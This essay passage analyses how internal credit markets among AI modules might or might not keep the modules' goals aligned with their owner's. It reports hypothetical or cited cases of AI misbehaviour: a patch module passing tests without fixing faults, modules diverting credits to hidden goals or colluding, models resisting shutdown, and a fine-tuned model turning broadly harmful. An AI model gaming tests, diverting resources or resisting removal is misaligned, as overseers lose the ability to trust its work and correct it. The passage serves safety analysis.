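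Software bidders can extract money by exploiting the market's rules. An owner that controls the order of events can prevent some of this by not selling places in the order and by using sealed bids or batches, but it cannot foresee every other weakness. Baum and Durdanovic's agents found credit that programming errors had let into the system, and Ethereum's bots learned to copy any profitable transaction they saw waiting. When Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos tried in 2020 to rescue money from a faulty program, a bot copied their transaction and took the money first. In the software-writing system, a patch module that could read drafted fixes before anyone had paid for them could submit one as its own. The owner can hide each draft until it is sold, but the test modules would then have to bid for work they had not seen.

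## Whether prices would keep the modules' goals together

Ethereum's bots profited from gaps in the rules. Even if the owner of the software-writing system has closed such gaps, so that no module can steal, trade under a false name or copy a draft before paying for it, the modules may still have goals that the owner doesn't share. For example, training might have left the search module with a preference for long, elaborate drafts, or with an aim that nobody has noticed. An internal market seems to make this tolerable, because it pays modules for their work, whatever their reasons for doing it.

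### Why behaviour might follow the money

As in an agoric system, a module that earns too few credits eventually loses its processor time and memory, whatever its goals. *Markets and Computation* offers a rule for staying solvent that even a small program can follow, which is to sell its product for more than its inputs cost. A producer that does this adds value as judged by the rest of the system.

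Suppose a drafted fix sells for 10 credits. The search module buys the located fault for 2 credits and spends 4 on processor time for a plain draft, leaving a margin of 4. If it spends another 5 credits on embellishments that the test module won't pay more for, it loses 1 credit a round, and a balance of 20 runs out after 20 rounds. This happens even if the owner doesn't know that the search module favors elaborate drafts.

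Budgets also limit what a module that strays from the system's goals can do before it goes bankrupt. If a controller grants machine hours on request, a module with a persuasive request might take over many machines. In a market, a module with 20 credits can buy only 20 credits' worth of machine time, however it plans to use that time.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also argue that if part of the system works badly, the owner can add a trader that profits by correcting it. They connect this with "complete feedback", the idea that a trainer should be able to make any change it wants to an AI system. They admit the claim still needs formal results, and it holds only if the incentives are right to begin with.

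The market acts only on behaviour that costs or earns credits. If a module's aims differ from the owner's but happen to call for the same work, it will not lose credits and its aims will not change. It may behave differently once it has enough credits to do so.

### What a solvent module can divert

With a margin of 4 credits a round, the search module can spend up to 4 credits every round on goals of its own without ever going bankrupt. Over 100 rounds, that is 400 credits, as much processor time as 100 plain drafts. If rival search modules bid the price of a located fault up from 2 to 5, the margin falls to 1, and the module can divert at most 1 credit a round. Competition that narrows margins should therefore reduce diversion too. This is an inference from the accounting, and no work on these markets seems to have proved it or tested it experimentally.

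Selection by wealth adds some pressure against diverting credits, even where margins are wide. In the Hayek machine, an agent copied itself when it had more than ten times the standard starting sum. With a starting sum of 20, a search module that saves its whole margin of 4 credits per round reaches that threshold in about 45 rounds, while one that diverts 3 of the 4 needs about 180. The module that saves more multiplies faster, and its copies then bid up the price of located faults.

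But the owner can't push margins down to zero, because Gemp and colleagues found that modules need a profit to take part. A module also needs a reserve for failures. At a margin of 1, the search module spends 9 credits on each draft, so one unsold draft cancels the profit from nine sold ones. If more than one draft in ten fails, the module needs a wider margin, and it can divert any part of that margin it doesn't lose on failures. The owner could cover the losses instead, but then a module that diverts too much would no longer risk bankruptcy.

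Competition also helps only if the rivals have different goals. Suppose every search module is a copy with the same side interest, and each treats 3 credits of diversion as part of the cost of a draft. None will bid more than 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 for a located fault, so the diversion continues however many copies compete. Extra copies make honest bidding work in Chang and colleagues' theorem, but they would not help here. Only a search module without the side interest could profitably outbid the others. Colluding rivals could preserve their margins in a similar way.

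The margin also limits a module's credits, not the damage it can do. A module can save for 100 rounds and spend 400 credits at once, unless the owner makes balances expire or charges rent on them. Some harmful acts cost almost nothing. The processor time needed to slip a security flaw into a draft may cost a fraction of a credit.

### When the owner pays for the wrong thing

A market passes on the payer's judgement, including its mistakes. Suppose the user in the same example pays for any fix that passes the tests. An honest repair still costs 4 credits to draft, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault costs 1. If either draft sells for 10, a located fault is worth 6 to an honest drafter and 9 to one that cheats, so the cheating drafter wins the auction. The price of faults that can be patched this way then rises above 6, and the reader module earns more by looking for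 them. The user's mistake has changed the work of the reader module, which never dealt with the user and never cheated. Competition, which limited diversion, makes this problem worse by driving out honest drafters faster.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI system's reward to writing a contract, which can't cover every circumstance. They conclude that although AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

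They also ask when mistaken buyers would distort prices, in a setting where AI agents shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. Prices still reflect people's real wants if each buyer is too small to move the price, and if the errors are independent and average out to zero. Neither condition is likely to hold inside one system. Suppose ten buyers each misjudge a draft's value by 2 credits, up or down at random and independently of each other. Their average judgement will typically be off by about 0.6 credits. If the ten buyers are copies of one model that make the same mistake, their average will be off by 2 credits.

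### When profit changes the modules

Selection can change the modules' goals even if every module starts out wanting what the owner wants. Suppose ten identical search modules care only about the owner's interests, and the owner pays 10 credits for any repair. A few hard repairs cost 14 credits to draft but are worth far more than that to the owner. A devoted module takes them on and loses 4 credits each time. Then a small change to one module's instructions leads it to decline hard repairs, and its balance grows. If the owner copies the richest modules and removes the bankrupt ones, later generations will mostly decline hard repairs, even if no module ever wants money.

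Economy of Minds selected its agents in roughly this way, but its societies may have trained on too few tasks for such a drift to appear.

Training that changes a model's parameters could have wider effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write insecure code. The model then suggested that a user who had trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. The result shows that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to that task. It doesn't show that training for profit makes models selfish, because the researchers had trained the model on bad behaviour. Hadfield and Koh also cite tests in which models resisted being shut down. If the modules might resist removal, the owner should keep the code that removes bankrupt modules out of their reach.

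If the modules do share the owner's goal, the owner doesn't need payment to motivate them. Miller and Drexler count shared interest among coworkers as one reason firms spend less on negotiation and accounting than markets do. The owner could still post prices only as information, as in the 100-hour example, and decide which modules to keep on other grounds. That would remove the pressure that produced the modules that declined hard repairs. But the owner would have to know that the modules share its goal, and payment was appealing because it seemed to make this knowledge unnecessary.

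### A single reasoner made of traders

Two mathematical theories go further and treat a single reasoner as a market. In both, the traders' motives make no difference because of features that a market of language models lacks.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) examines how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes the reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The paper treats each claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability as the share's price. A reasoner that gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent must buy or sell shares in that claim at 50 cents.

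The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy with a reasonable running time (one that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size) can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, states the main theorem that a computer program can meet this standard whatever process supplies it with proofs. Meeting the standard leads to good habits of reasoning. For example, if the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to any claim that a particular distant digit is a 7. If it kept the price at 30 cents, a trader could sell such shares and profit from about nine in ten of them.

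These traders serve the reasoner whatever their own goals, because proofs determine what the shares pay. A trader can't change a proof's result by persuasion or exploit a badly written test as the cheating drafter did. But the theorem covers beliefs, not actions. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm does not make decisions, uses computation inefficiently, and has its good properties only in the long run or in the limit.

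Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extended the approach to decisions. Their agent faces one choice after another and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. It considers a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent they construct works as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less.
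2. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward that actually follows.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, which shrinks as the rounds go by.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if some distant binary digit of π is a 1, and nothing otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option and promises 0.6 breaks even every time. One that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 gets 0.5 on average. It loses an average of 0.4 whenever it pays its full promise, so it soon has too little wealth to win.

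The allowance lets new hypotheses compete and unlucky ones try again. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) credits in round n. After 1,000 rounds, the second hypothesis has received about 1.9 credits, and all the hypotheses together about 12.3. The winning hypotheses can't lose more than they have received, so over those rounds the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 a round on average. Baum and Durdanovic found that credits from outside the system ruined their market, but here the outside credits added each round shrink towards zero.

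Oesterheld and colleagues call any agent that meets two conditions a "boundedly rational inductive agent". First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of what the hypothesis promised by an ever-growing total. They prove that if some option reliably gives at least a certain reward, and a program can identify that option efficiently, the agent eventually gets at least that reward on average. They also prove that an algorithm can meet both conditions using only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses need.

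Neither condition mentions the hypotheses' goals, and three features of the theory limit what it implies for modules that have goals:

- The reward comes from outside. A hypothesis that earns 0.9 by deceiving whoever sets the reward does as well as one that earns 0.9 honestly.
- Wealth buys only the chance to be followed. A hypothesis can't spend its surplus on anything else, whereas a language model's credits buy processor time that it can use for any purpose. An owner could imitate this rule by letting credits buy the right to act and giving each winner a fixed amount of processor time for the job.
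- The agent learns to choose whatever pays most in the present round. If a choice pays well now and does harm later, the theory gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

The hypotheses can also include every program below a certain running time, so each successful hypothesis eventually faces competitors that recommend the same options and promise more. A system with a dozen modules has far less competition.

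Oesterheld and colleagues also studied two such agents playing a game against each other. The agents can settle close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee on its own. They can therefore learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. But they can also settle on many worse outcomes, so following this standard of rationality doesn't guarantee that two systems will work together.

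### Whether the traders would merge

If the modules do have different goals, the market as a whole may not pursue any single goal. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that nobody can exploit an efficient market through a cycle of losing trades, but that its choices depend on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which depends on its history. In the software-writing system, if the search module earned more one month, it would have more to spend afterward, and the system would do more drafting than if the test module had earned more. The market wouldn't reverse this, because its traders never decide to give their wealth to each other.

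Wentworth compared such a system to a committee that changes course only if all its members agree. He claimed that such a committee doesn't waste resources and can represent any system with consistent preferences over a finite set of options.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew the second claim after Nate Soares, one of Garrabrant's co-authors, persuaded him that the members would do better by making contracts. Soares wrote up part of their exchange in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In the example from *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David share a pizza. Other people offer to swap it for randomly chosen pizzas, and the two accept only if both prefer the new topping.

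| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If this moves 10 per cent of the outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 on average. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a group will keep making such contracts until it acts like one agent with one ranking of all the options.

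This kind of agreement would not reassure an owner of software modules. The modules would reach their single ranking by bargaining among themselves, without the owner, so their shared goals could differ from the owner's. If the search module prefers elaborate drafts and the test module prefers long test runs, the merged agent might favour both, even if that made the results worse for the user.

The argument for merging has gaps, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists some of them. John and David have to expect the same offers, or they may not find probabilities that suit both. They look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Their bargaining could also break down. In a comment on the paper, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that it considers only one way of choosing, in which members veto any immediate loss without looking ahead. Thornley had proposed building AI systems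 with incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down, and his proposal would fail if such systems always had reason to complete their preferences. A system that planned ahead could avoid ending up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, without ever ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

In a closed market, the owner decides whether modules may make binding contracts with each other. Forbidding such contracts would make merging harder, but would also rule out useful arrangements, such as a test module's promise to buy the next ten drafts.

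### Budgets and shared missions

*Virtual Agent Economies* considers how people could steer markets of AI agents that serve many different users. It proposes giving every user's agents the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as processor time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share, including any unspent money, to their own. Large bids might need a person's approval. Users might also exchange the currency for a fixed budget of computation or of actions in the outside world.

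Equal budgets are meant to be fair to users, and a single owner doesn't have that reason to treat its modules equally. *Virtual Agent Economies* also notes that equal money doesn't give agents equal influence, because more capable agents bid better and get more from what they buy. But the other limits would help with diversion. An approval rule for large bids would catch a module that saves 400 credits and tries to spend them at once, although it would also delay legitimate purchases.

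In the proposed "mission economy", all of a market's rewards encourage progress towards a shared objective, such as slowing climate change. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests that agents may be easier to align with one clearly stated mission than with human values in general. It also reports criticisms of mission-based policy by Kirchherr and colleagues (2023), including that complex problems don't fit simple objectives and that progress on one mission can do harm elsewhere. It warns that advanced agents may find ways to collect rewards without doing the work the rewards are meant to encourage. The rewards in a mission economy would therefore need to be accurate, just as the owner's payments for tested fixes did.

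Using several currencies, each tied to its own objective, could limit the damage from a badly chosen reward. In the software-writing system, modules might earn one kind of credit for repairs and another for finding security flaws. A module that had earned many repair credits from patches that did nothing but pass the tests could not use them to win security work. The owner would lose some of the benefit of a common price, since modules could no longer compare the value of an hour spent on each kind of work.

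Besides prices, *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes automatic monitors that flag suspicious activity, a second automatic layer that can freeze an agent's account while it gathers evidence, and people who review the hardest cases. The full system is untested, and the paper recommends starting with small trials, such as managing the energy use of a university campus. Freezing an account would stop a module from spending its savings. But the monitors would first have to tell credits spent on the job from credits diverted to other ends, though both appear in the ledger as payments for processor time.
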